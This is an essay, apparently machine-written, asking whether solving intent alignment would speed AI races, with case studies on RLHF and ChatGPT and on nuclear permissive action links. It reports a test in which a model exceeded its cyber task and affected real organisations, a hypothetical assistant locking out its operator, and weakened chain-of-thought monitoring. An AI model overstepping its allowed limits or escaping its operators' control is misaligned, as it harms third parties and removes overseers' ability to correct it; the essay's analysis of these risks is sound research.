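# Whether solving intent alignment would speed up AI races

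## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people set for them. Most people who worry about AI see progress in alignment as clearly good, since a system that follows its instructions seems safer than one that ignores them. Some writers doubt this because they think companies and states now develop AI more slowly than they could, partly for fear of losing control of a very capable system. They argue that a reliable way to keep such systems obedient would remove that fear, and that competitors might then race, leading to misuse, war or the concentration of power in a few hands. Others reply that the gain in safety would outweigh the harm from the extra speed.

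The dispute affects whether people who want to lower the risk from AI fund alignment research or efforts to slow AI down. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) describe this choice as not obvious. If solving alignment speeds up the race, a donor who funds both is partly undermining their own effort to slow AI down.

### Four terms

*Intent alignment* means that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good. For example, if a shopkeeper asks an intent-aligned assistant to reorder whatever is running low, it tries to order those goods and nothing else. If it misreads a label and buys the wrong flour, it is still intent-aligned, because it was trying to do what the shopkeeper wanted.

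*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. For example, the shopkeeper's assistant starts buying stock nobody asked for, and the shopkeeper cannot cancel the orders because the assistant has changed the password. A recent case meets the first part of this definition but not the second. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute could still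 change its methods, however, and it no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

*Misuse* is harm that an AI system does because its operator wanted it done. For example, a swindler might have an assistant write convincing letters to pensioners in the name of their bank. If the swindler counts as the operator, intent alignment alone doesn't prevent this, and it may make the assistant more dependable for the swindler. If the operator is instead a company that runs the model for millions of customers, it may want the model to refuse swindlers, and an intent-aligned model would then refuse them. Whoever gives the model its final orders, which might be the company or a government, could still misuse it.

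An *AI race* is a competition in which each developer or state gains by reaching a level of AI capability before its rivals. For example, if two bookkeeping software firms both know that accountants will settle on whichever first offers an AI that can file a tax return unaided, each firm has a reason to release its AI a little before the AI is ready.

### The five premises

The *restraint argument* is the claim that fear of losing control slows competitors, so removing the fear would speed them up. Stated as a warning, it has five premises.

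1. Competitors fear losing control of advanced AI. This is false if the people who set budgets and release dates do not share their researchers' worry, and only half true if one side of a race has the fear and the other lacks it. Some researchers certainly have it. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. But Smith also wants to make China "properly scared", which suggests that he does not think it is scared yet.

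2. The fear slows them. This is false if frightened competitors carry on at the same speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, objects that the companies went on releasing stronger models. Sincere fear might also buy very little time. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a fallback plan in which safety-minded companies pause together, but only for as long as their joint lead over the nearest less cautious company lasts. His examples are leads of two months and six.

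3. Reliable obedience removes the fear. This is false if competitors do not trust the method that is supposed to produce obedience. It is also false if what they dread is a rival's uncontrolled AI, because a state that has made its own systems safe can still suffer from somebody else's.

4. Nothing else slows them as much. This is false if shortages of chips, electricity or money set the pace, or if the law does, or the fear of misuse. The last of these already costs companies something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a statement in which Amodei says that Anthropic put strong biological safeguards on its models after worrying trial results, at a commercial cost. A company with perfectly obedient models would have the same reason to keep those safeguards.

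5. Faster racing with obedient AI is dangerous. This is false if obedient systems prevent more harm than they cause, for instance by strengthening defences faster than attackers improve, or if the benefits of having them sooner outweigh the added danger.

The first four premises support the prediction that competitors would speed up. The fifth turns that prediction into a warning, since someone who accepts the first four can still welcome the faster pace. Each premise can also be true to a greater or lesser degree. If fear of losing control delays a decade of development by only a few weeks, removing that fear would hardly matter, even though every premise would be true to some extent.

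### Problems that leaders can see and problems they cannot

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI risk, published a version of the argument in November 2025 that depends on which safety problems decision-makers understand. He calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can at least follow it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while it remains unsolved. *Illegible* problems are obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well go ahead without noticing that they are unsolved. Dai grants that legibility is a matter of degree and uses two classes for simplicity.

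If researchers solve a legible problem, leaders lose a reason to delay deployment. They deploy sooner, leaving less time to solve the illegible problems, which leaders don't wait for because they haven't recognized them. Dai concludes that, for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, for much the same reason as work on AI capability, since both bring deployment forward.

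Work on illegible problems does not have this effect, because a leader who never saw the problem was not waiting for a solution. Such work is also likely to be neglected, since researchers and funders tend to miss the same problems as leaders do. Dai ranks making illegible problems legible above all other tasks. Making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then hold back until somebody finds a solution. A researcher who tries to solve an illegible problem directly will probably fail. Even if the researcher succeeds, leaders who do not see what the solution is for may not build it into deployed systems.

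Dai foresees a different harm from the one in premise 5, where the AI obeys and people use it badly. In his version, a system is released early with faults that nobody in charge has noticed, and some of those faults could lead to loss of control. His argument would therefore hold even if fully obedient AI were harmless, as long as the released system was not fully obedient.

Dai anticipated the reply that obscure problems sometimes have familiar ones as prerequisites, an argument he credits in outline to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. On this view, researchers who learn to align today's models gain knowledge and skill they will need to align much stronger ones, and a ban on the easy work would leave them unprepared for the hard work. Dai questioned how strong this dependence is and asked whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work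 on.

The main objection in the discussion that followed was that leaders do not wait. One reader called Dai's starting point the "halt assumption" and pointed out that alignment problems were clearly unsolved and that nobody powerful was moving to halt. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third thought people under the right incentives could fail to notice problems that were easy to understand.

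If these readers are right, premise 2 fails and so does Dai's argument, because solving a legible problem cannot speed up developers who were not slowing down for it. Their evidence does not justify their confidence, though. The Pentagon's contract shows that an embarrassing chatbot did not deter a buyer, but it is weak evidence of what a chief executive would do if convinced that the company's next model would escape its control. Dai's argument also does not require developers to halt. A few months of extra testing before each release would be enough, if solving the legible problems removed those months.

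More generally, one commenter was suspicious of arguments that we should not do something good because people would respond badly to it. The commenter offered "good things are good" as the standard reply, without fully endorsing it. The response was that the same rule would excuse capability research, whose defenders also hope for a safe and powerful AI in the end and rely on other people not to deploy it too soon.

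### Why controllable AI might still lower the risk

Opponents of this argument can accept that competitors would speed up. They can argue that total risk is what matters, and that it can still fall if each step becomes safer by enough to outweigh the larger number of steps.

As an invented example, suppose a developer raises capability in ten steps over a decade, each with a 5% chance of a disaster through loss of control. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If alignment research cuts the chance per step to 0.5%, the total over ten steps falls to about 5%. The developer would have to take just over a hundred steps in the decade for the total to reach 40% again, and no one expects that fear alone is slowing development tenfold.

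If each step also carries a 2% chance of a disaster that somebody causes on purpose, which intent alignment does not reduce, then solving intent alignment lowers the risk per step from about 7% to about 2.5%, and a speed-up of a little under three times is enough to cancel the gain. A smaller speed-up would be enough if going faster also made misuse more likely, because rivals skimped on safeguards against it. With twice as many steps, for example, the benefit would disappear if the misuse risk rose from 2% to a little over 3% per step. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much faster competitors would go and how much of the danger came from misuse to begin with. Formal models of races include similar trade-offs, with competitors who choose their own speed.

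The opposing view also rests on the claim that a government cannot make reliable promises about an AI it cannot control. Suppose two states agree to keep out of each other's power grids, but a military AI agent belonging to one of them exceeds its orders, as Mythos 5 did in the British test, and breaks into the other's grid. The injured state cannot easily tell whether this was an accident or an attack. It also learns that it can put little trust in its rival's promises, even sincere ones. Reliable control would enable each government to keep such a promise, though either could still break it deliberately.

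Fear is an unreliable basis for restraint. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) separates *safety progress*, the ability to develop new levels of AI safely, from *capability restraint*, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. He argues that restraint between states that distrust each other is hard to sustain because research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to large numbers of chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes an agreement can produce more capable AI. Restraint can also do damage by concentrating power or by giving ground to authoritarian regimes. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, still wants the world to develop the ability to slow down, because safety progress takes time. But his account makes it harder to defend leaving alignment unsolved in order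 to keep competitors afraid, since the resulting slowdown might be short and incomplete.

### Partial, full and mistaken solutions

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different things when they say that somebody has "solved" alignment.

A full solution would make every AI system, including systems far more capable than people, try to do what its operator wants. This would remove almost all the danger of losing control, and the remaining risk would come mostly from misuse and conflict between people. The arithmetic above supports the opposing view most strongly in this case, unless misuse makes up most of the risk.

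A partial solution works on some failures, or up to some level of capability, and Dai's argument applies to it directly. Research is already moving fastest on the failures that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten of these, including deception, flattery of the user, and compliance with prompts meant to bypass a model's rules. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and improved it against public benchmarks. The best methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues excluded problems where no benchmark can settle whether a fix has worked, such as supervising an AI on tasks that people cannot judge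 well. A leader who watched only the benchmarks could see steady success even if research made no progress on those problems.

If people wrongly believe that a solution works, they become less afraid and competitors speed up, but each step is as risky as before. This leaves the opposing view without a reduction in risk to weigh against the extra speed. How likely this is depends on how well anyone can check whether a solution works.

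In late 2026 alignment was far from solved, and the checks for misalignment were weak. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) added that Anthropic's newer models could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading what it writes might catch less of what goes wrong.

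## Training chatbots to follow instructions, and the commercial race after ChatGPT

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the closest past example of research that made AI more obedient and may also have sped up competition. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers developed it from 2017 as a first step towards aligning much stronger systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and critics have argued ever since that RLHF helped start the commercial race in AI.

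### How the training works

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in the text of a huge number of web pages. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no tendency to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It replied with more requests for stories, presumably because writing prompts often appear in lists on the web. The version they had trained with human feedback wrote the story.

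Their training had three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.

2. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score.

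3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stood in for the contractors, who could never have ranked so many answers by hand.

If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The reward model can still be wrong, and a language model trained against it for long enough may learn to produce strange answers that score well but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore lowered the score by a penalty that grew as the language model drifted away from what it had learned in step 1.

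Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, later said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he did not expect the 2022 method to work on much stronger systems, because it assumes people can tell which of two answers is better. Developers still use demonstrations and preferences, but AI models now do much of the judging, often against written principles. Much of the training also uses mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the result.

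### A safety cost below zero

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models, called InstructGPT, on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of the training. Contractors who compared the answers preferred those from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to those from the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still chose it 71% of the time when the researchers added examples of how to follow instructions to GPT-3's prompts.

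The test favoured InstructGPT somewhat, since the prompts came from people using earlier versions of it and some raters had helped to train it. But the result held up on prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and with raters who had produced none of the training data. The raters were judging whether an answer did what the prompt asked, and the small model did this better than one more than a hundred times larger. That doesn't mean it knew as much as the larger model. On a test of truthfulness, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

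A *safety cost* is the speed or performance that a developer gives up to make its system safer. InstructGPT had one at first because its training made it worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original web text back into the training recovered most of the loss. The two main training runs for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that went into GPT-3. Leike guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the whole effort, including staff and contractors, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3.

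In return, OpenAI got a product that most of its customers preferred to a model of the same size without this training. Leike therefore said that the training clearly made the model more usable, since a raw model is hard to work with because it hasn't been trained to help. Even a company that cared nothing about safety would have had a good reason to pay for the training.

InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful instructions too, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. They acknowledged that making models better at following users' intentions also makes them easier to misuse. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can drive customers away, and Leike thought that even a 10% loss of performance might be too much in a competitive market. His example was DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than the rival image generators Stable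 Diffusion and Midjourney. More people adopted the rivals, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022), the launch post, said that the company had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, plus conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model came from a series that had finished training early that year. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said in *MIT Technology Review*'s *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the team had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

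Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released to the public, and its executives at first defended their caution. Robison (2022) reported in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* that James Manyika, a senior vice president, was urging thoughtfulness about the risks five days after ChatGPT came out. When employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, AI chief Jeff Dean answered that wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer*.

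The caution did not last the month. Citing a memo and an audio recording, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that December that Google's management had declared a "code red". The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had changed the work of numerous groups, and the company had moved teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023. A day later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched one in its Bing search engine. Google has since put pressure on OpenAI too. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive declared his own code red and postponed the company's advertising plans to put more people on improving ChatGPT.

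The memo and the dates leave little doubt that ChatGPT changed Google's plans. It is much less clear how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

### The dispute over cause

Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, presents the critics' argument in *ASI existential risk*. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept. Its success then helped set off a race backed by enormous sums of money. Nielsen expects each further improvement in alignment will likewise make the next generation of AI more attractive to buy, and so bring dangerous capabilities closer.

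Christiano (2023) had already answered an earlier version of this charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed it for profit as it came to matter more. He also expected safety researchers to account for only a small share of progress in capability, since they were few and were not trying to speed it up. Holding RLHF back would also have had a drawback, he argued, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then increased spending more abruptly once they noticed. He compared holding it back to opposing improvements in the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

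He guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

One critic replied that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano could accept that figure once it was clear that the critic was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He thought an increase of that size would bring human-level general AI forward by a week or two. He estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Neither could test these estimates, and both were writing in early 2023, before most of the AI spending that followed ChatGPT's release.

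Even sixteen weeks is not long, but the critic was more worried that ChatGPT had brought Google and Microsoft into direct competition. The critic expected both companies to be less careful and harder to regulate than the laboratories that had led until then.

### What would have happened without RLHF

The InstructGPT results suggest a bigger gap than Christiano's claim that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF. Raters preferred the full InstructGPT to a version trained only with the first step, imitation, about 73% of the time, although this doesn't tell us how many users a slightly worse chatbot would have lost. Christiano relied instead on two later OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and the other by RLHF, and reported only modest differences. But a commenter pointed out that the first model had imitated the answers human reviewers rated highest, so it had benefited from human feedback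 too.

The critic's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious within days of its launch for its hostility to users. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, in which case it might show what a chatbot was like without the technique. Another participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

All of this concerns only the last two steps of the training. Training a model to imitate helpful answers also makes it do what its user wants, so chatbots would still have been fairly obedient without RLHF. Without either kind of training, developers would have had only raw text predictors to sell, and those seem unlikely to have reached 100 million users within two months.

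That situation would probably not have lasted, because the training was cheap and made the product better. Shortly before ChatGPT, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had introduced Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Sparrow shows that OpenAI was not the only company able to use the method, but it is weak evidence that others would have found it on their own, since DeepMind researchers had helped Christiano develop it in 2017. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He had an interest in making the gap sound small, but Google did have LaMDA, so a delay of months seems more likely than one of years.

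### Why Google had held back

Google had several reasons to keep LaMDA from the public. Chatbots mixed fiction with fact and could produce biased or hateful text, which might have damaged the brand. They also threatened advertising, which brought in more than 80% of the company's income, because people who get a full answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. Google's executives did not cite loss of control as a reason, and nobody was holding chatbots back for fear of it, so the case cannot test the central claim of the restraint argument.

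Google also did not wait to solve the problems it did fear. Pichai recalled that its chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT appeared, but the rival's launch was enough to end Google's caution. Goldman describes the faults that remained after Google began releasing products, including AI-written search advice to eat glue and rocks. This fits the objection to Wei Dai that leaders do not wait for safety problems to be solved, although an embarrassing chatbot is a much smaller danger than loss of control.

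OpenAI's account of the launch is closer to the restraint argument. In its launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" and counted these among the safety measures in place for the release. Rude and invented answers are among the most legible safety problems, in Dai's sense, and reducing them may well have made it easier to release ChatGPT to the public. OpenAI did not say in the post whether it would otherwise have waited.

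The clearer link between following instructions and faster AI development was commercial. People wanted a model that did what they asked, and ChatGPT's popularity gave OpenAI and its rivals a reason to spend more on their next models. Better intent alignment could increase spending again, even if no company fears losing control of its AI. A bank will pay more for an AI agent it can trust to move money unsupervised than for one that a clerk has to watch.

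## Electronic locks on nuclear weapons and their deployment in Europe

Fear of losing control of its nuclear weapons affected where the United States put them. Early in 1961 the new Kennedy administration stopped supplying warheads to allied forces in Europe, worried that somebody might fire one without the president's permission. It resumed in 1962, when it had a plan to fit the weapons with *permissive action links* (PALs), coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. If PALs persuaded American leaders to station more weapons abroad, then better control led to wider deployment of something dangerous, as the restraint argument predicts.

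### How the locks work

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use and never otherwise. These requirements conflict because a lock that stops a deranged officer can also stop a loyal one who has a valid order, if the code does not reach him or the mechanism jams. Commanders who expected a Soviet attack to cut their communications within minutes had good reason to worry about this.

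Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out what a lock might be for in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which forms part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single psychotic individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using weapons on their own initiative in a crisis or in battle.
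4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the equipment then available would probably stop an individual and would certainly deter troops. It could not fully achieve the fourth aim, because thieves with enough time might bypass the lock. To achieve that aim, engineers would have to design a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass its lock.

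The first locks were simple. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles were to get an electro-mechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until the lock received a preset number. For bombs that were hard to refit, Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap. It would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the crew had to insert before the weapon could work. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for artillery shells and short-range missiles, in safes that could destroy their contents.

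A thief with enough time can open a four-digit combination lock by trying every code. There are 10,000 combinations, so at one every five seconds, trying them all would take about 14 hours. Later PALs have longer codes and disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong tries. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows ten tries, for example, a thief who guesses has a one in 100,000 chance of opening it.

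Designers also built the later locks deep into the weapon so that nobody could cut them out. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher who has studied PALs from public documents, quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to removing tonsils from the wrong end. The codes now travel in encrypted form. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (Kristensen, 2005) describes a system that the United States first put into operation on its bombs in Europe in November 2001. Its equipment fits in a kit the size of a small suitcase. The bombs are there partly for allied aircraft to carry, but the United States keeps the codes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group.

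### What Congress found in 1960

The United States sent nuclear weapons to Europe for years before anyone fitted them with electronic locks. *United States Nuclear Weapons Deployments Abroad, 1950-1977* (Norris, 1999) dates the first arrivals to September 1954 in Britain and March 1955 in West Germany. Italy, France, Turkey, the Netherlands and Greece had all received some by October 1960.

Many of these weapons were for American units, but others were for allied ones. The ally owned the aircraft or the missile, and American soldiers were supposed to keep the warhead until war came, because US law required American custody in peacetime. This was difficult to reconcile with the alliance's quick-reaction alert, in which allied aircraft stood ready to take off at short notice with American bombs already attached.

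At the end of 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with them, later recalled finding loaded allied fighter-bombers guarded by a single young American soldier with a rifle. The soldier could have done very little if the pilots had decided to leave.

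The committee called this kind of custody "fictional" and said that in practice the United States and its allies possessed the weapons jointly. It also worried about sabotage at a missile site in Italy, political instability in Italy and Turkey, and a growing chance of accidents. Its proposals included more American guards, independent American vehicles for removing warheads in an emergency, and new ways of arming and disarming the weapons to prevent misuse. Chet Holifield, the California congressman who led the inspection, sent the report to the new administration and offered to discuss it.

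The committee's fears had already delayed at least one deployment. In early 1960 it objected so strongly to a plan to put American nuclear rockets on British fighters that the Eisenhower administration did not pursue it. But when Holifield asked Eisenhower not to submit a nuclear agreement with Italy to Congress until the committee had reconsidered the whole arrangement, Eisenhower submitted it anyway, three days before he left office.

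### Kennedy's pause and his order

When Kennedy took office, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted most new deliveries to the allies until plans for PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents. Kennedy also wondered whether the existing arrangements "actually conformed to law".

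On 1 May 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the Joint Committee that the pause was over. According to the minutes, *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), about 500 warheads had gone to Europe for allied forces before the pause. Kennedy had now approved about 1,000 more, of which 125 were for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. By July about 1,580 warheads would be assigned to allied forces.

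Kennedy had attached conditions. Neither American nor allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert could carry two-stage weapons, the most powerful kind, and Turkish strike aircraft would get no bombs for the time being. PALs were to have top priority, starting with the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. But when Holifield asked about timing, Gilpatric said the warheads would go out before the locks were installed.

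Gilpatric gave political and military reasons for resuming the deliveries. The United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads, and refusing to supply the warheads would look like bad faith. The Soviet forces facing those allies already had nuclear weapons. Senator Henry Jackson objected that this was proliferation, whatever the administration called it, and asked why the allies' strike aircraft could not carry conventional bombs. Bundy replied that the allies might conclude the United States would not defend Europe, and that the alternative to a single NATO nuclear force was a series of national ones. The committee did not ask the administration to stop the deliveries.

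Four weeks later Wiesner gave Kennedy five options for a crash programme of locks. The smallest covered only the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would be complete by June 1963. The largest covered every nuclear weapon the United States had assigned to NATO, including those for its own troops and for aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), and also ordered urgent research on better locks. The following March his government gave the programme top priority, as the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records.

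Kennedy chose the largest option, so the locks constrained American soldiers as well as foreign ones. According to Bellovin, concern about allies originally motivated the technology, but Wiesner's list of dangers also included American forces.

### Resistance in the armed forces

Many officers disliked the locks because a weapon without its code is useless in a war, an objection Wiesner's memorandum tried to answer. Some people had also asked whether installing the equipment so quickly would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the devices were too simple for that and that the real difficulty was getting the codes to the right people. Headquarters at any level could hold the codes. If necessary, the president could release them to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the same readiness and degree of control that existed before the locks.

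This made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that the safety they provided depended on who had the codes. Civilians had reason to doubt that the armed forces shared their view of who should have them. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of the National Security Archive's commentary, quotes Pender, a State Department official who read military papers on the subject in 1961. He came away feeling that units in the field would use the weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president.

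The locks spread slowly beyond NATO's weapons. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials put off deciding whether to put them on the Minuteman, the Air Force's long-range missile, until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said in 2004 that when the missiles got a launch code, the Air Force set it to eight zeros so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, pointed out that Blair was describing a control on launching the missile, not a PAL in the warhead. If Blair was right, the episode still shows how easily an organisation that resents a safeguard can keep it in place but make it worthless.

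Some nuclear weapons in Europe never got a lock. The Davy Crockett, a small weapon with a range of 2.4 miles that a crew of three could fire from a jeep, was too small for a PAL. Officials worried that a crew might fire it without authorisation in a crisis, but the Army kept it in West Germany until 1967.

In July 1974 Greece and Turkey, two NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, went to war over Cyprus. The US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted to know if the weapons were safe. An aide reported that American custodians were still in charge, but that at one air base Greek or Turkish soldiers had tried to get in and their own country's airmen had kept them out. The custodians hurried the bombs from the alert aircraft back to bunkers. Kristensen links this scare, along with terrorism in Europe and poor security in the Pacific, to a new effort on the locks. By the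 end of 1976 all American tactical nuclear weapons had PALs, twelve years after Wiesner's target date for NATO.

### The number of warheads in Europe

Nobody outside government has a complete official count for each year. The National Security Archive's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* (2015) describes an unsuccessful attempt to get the yearly totals for 1950 to 1991. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, gave a figure of 7,000 in September 1966 and said the number had doubled in five years, which implies about 3,500 in 1961. The archive's historians estimated about 4,000 for the period by working out the scale of a Pentagon chart whose figures the censor had removed.

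| Date | American warheads in Europe | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| September 1954 | First weapons arrive | Norris |
| 1961 | About 3,500 | Half of McNamara's figure for 1966 |
| 1966 | About 7,000 | National Security Archive |
| 1971 | About 7,300 (the peak) | Kristensen |
| 1980 | About 5,800 | Kristensen |
| 1985 | Nearly 6,000 | Kristensen |
| 1990 | Nearly 4,000 | Kristensen |
| June 1991 | Under 2,500 | Kristensen |
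| 2005 | 480 | Kristensen |
| 2021 | About 100 | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |

These totals include weapons for American forces, which were the majority throughout the early years. If there were about 3,500 warheads in 1961 and 500 were for allies, six out of seven were for American forces. Estimates for single regions are less complete. Norris puts the total for Greece, Italy and Turkey at 408 in 1961 and 478 in 1962.

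### Did the locks lead to more weapons?

The argument that the locks increased deployment rests on the pause in supply. Congress objected to sharing weapons that allies might seize, and Kennedy stopped supplying them, then resumed when locks were on the way. At the May briefing, the committee heard that it would be undesirable to give the public more details about the aircraft on alert until the locks had made American custody "more effective". This suggests that officials expected the locks to make the arrangement easier to defend. The number of warheads also doubled over the five years in which the programme got under way.

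Much of the timing does not fit, however. Before the first lock, thousands of weapons were already in seven of the eight European countries that would eventually have them. About 1,000 additional warheads for the allies, nearly a third of the increase between 1961 and 1966, were due to arrive by July 1962. NSAM 160 was only a few weeks old by then, and even the smallest lock programme was at least a year from completion. Locks therefore cannot have made those deliveries safe, although the promise that they would be added later may have made the deliveries acceptable.

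The growth also had other causes. The American stockpile grew from 1,169 warheads in 1953 to 22,229 in 1961, so many were available to send. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, an Army general put his service's total requirement at 151,000 warheads, including 20,000 for allies. New weapons continued to reach West Germany as they were produced, including the Sergeant missile in 1963, the Pershing in 1964 and a nuclear shell for ordinary artillery in 1965. Most of this buildup was for a war plan that relied on nuclear weapons to stop a larger Soviet army, and that reliance began long before the PAL.

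Political events could also determine deployment regardless of the locks. The Jupiters were due to receive PALs first, but the United States withdrew them from Italy and Turkey by June 1963, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Wiesner had expected the first stage of the programme to finish that month. Kennedy had secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey to end the Cuban missile crisis.

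The later figures are also evidence against a simple link between better control and larger deployments. When the last tactical weapons got their PALs in 1976, the number in Europe was already falling. If better control had encouraged American leaders to deploy more, that number should have risen or at least held steady. The alarm of 1974 contributed to both the extra locks and the first large withdrawals, since Schlesinger's reviews had found more weapons in Europe than were needed.

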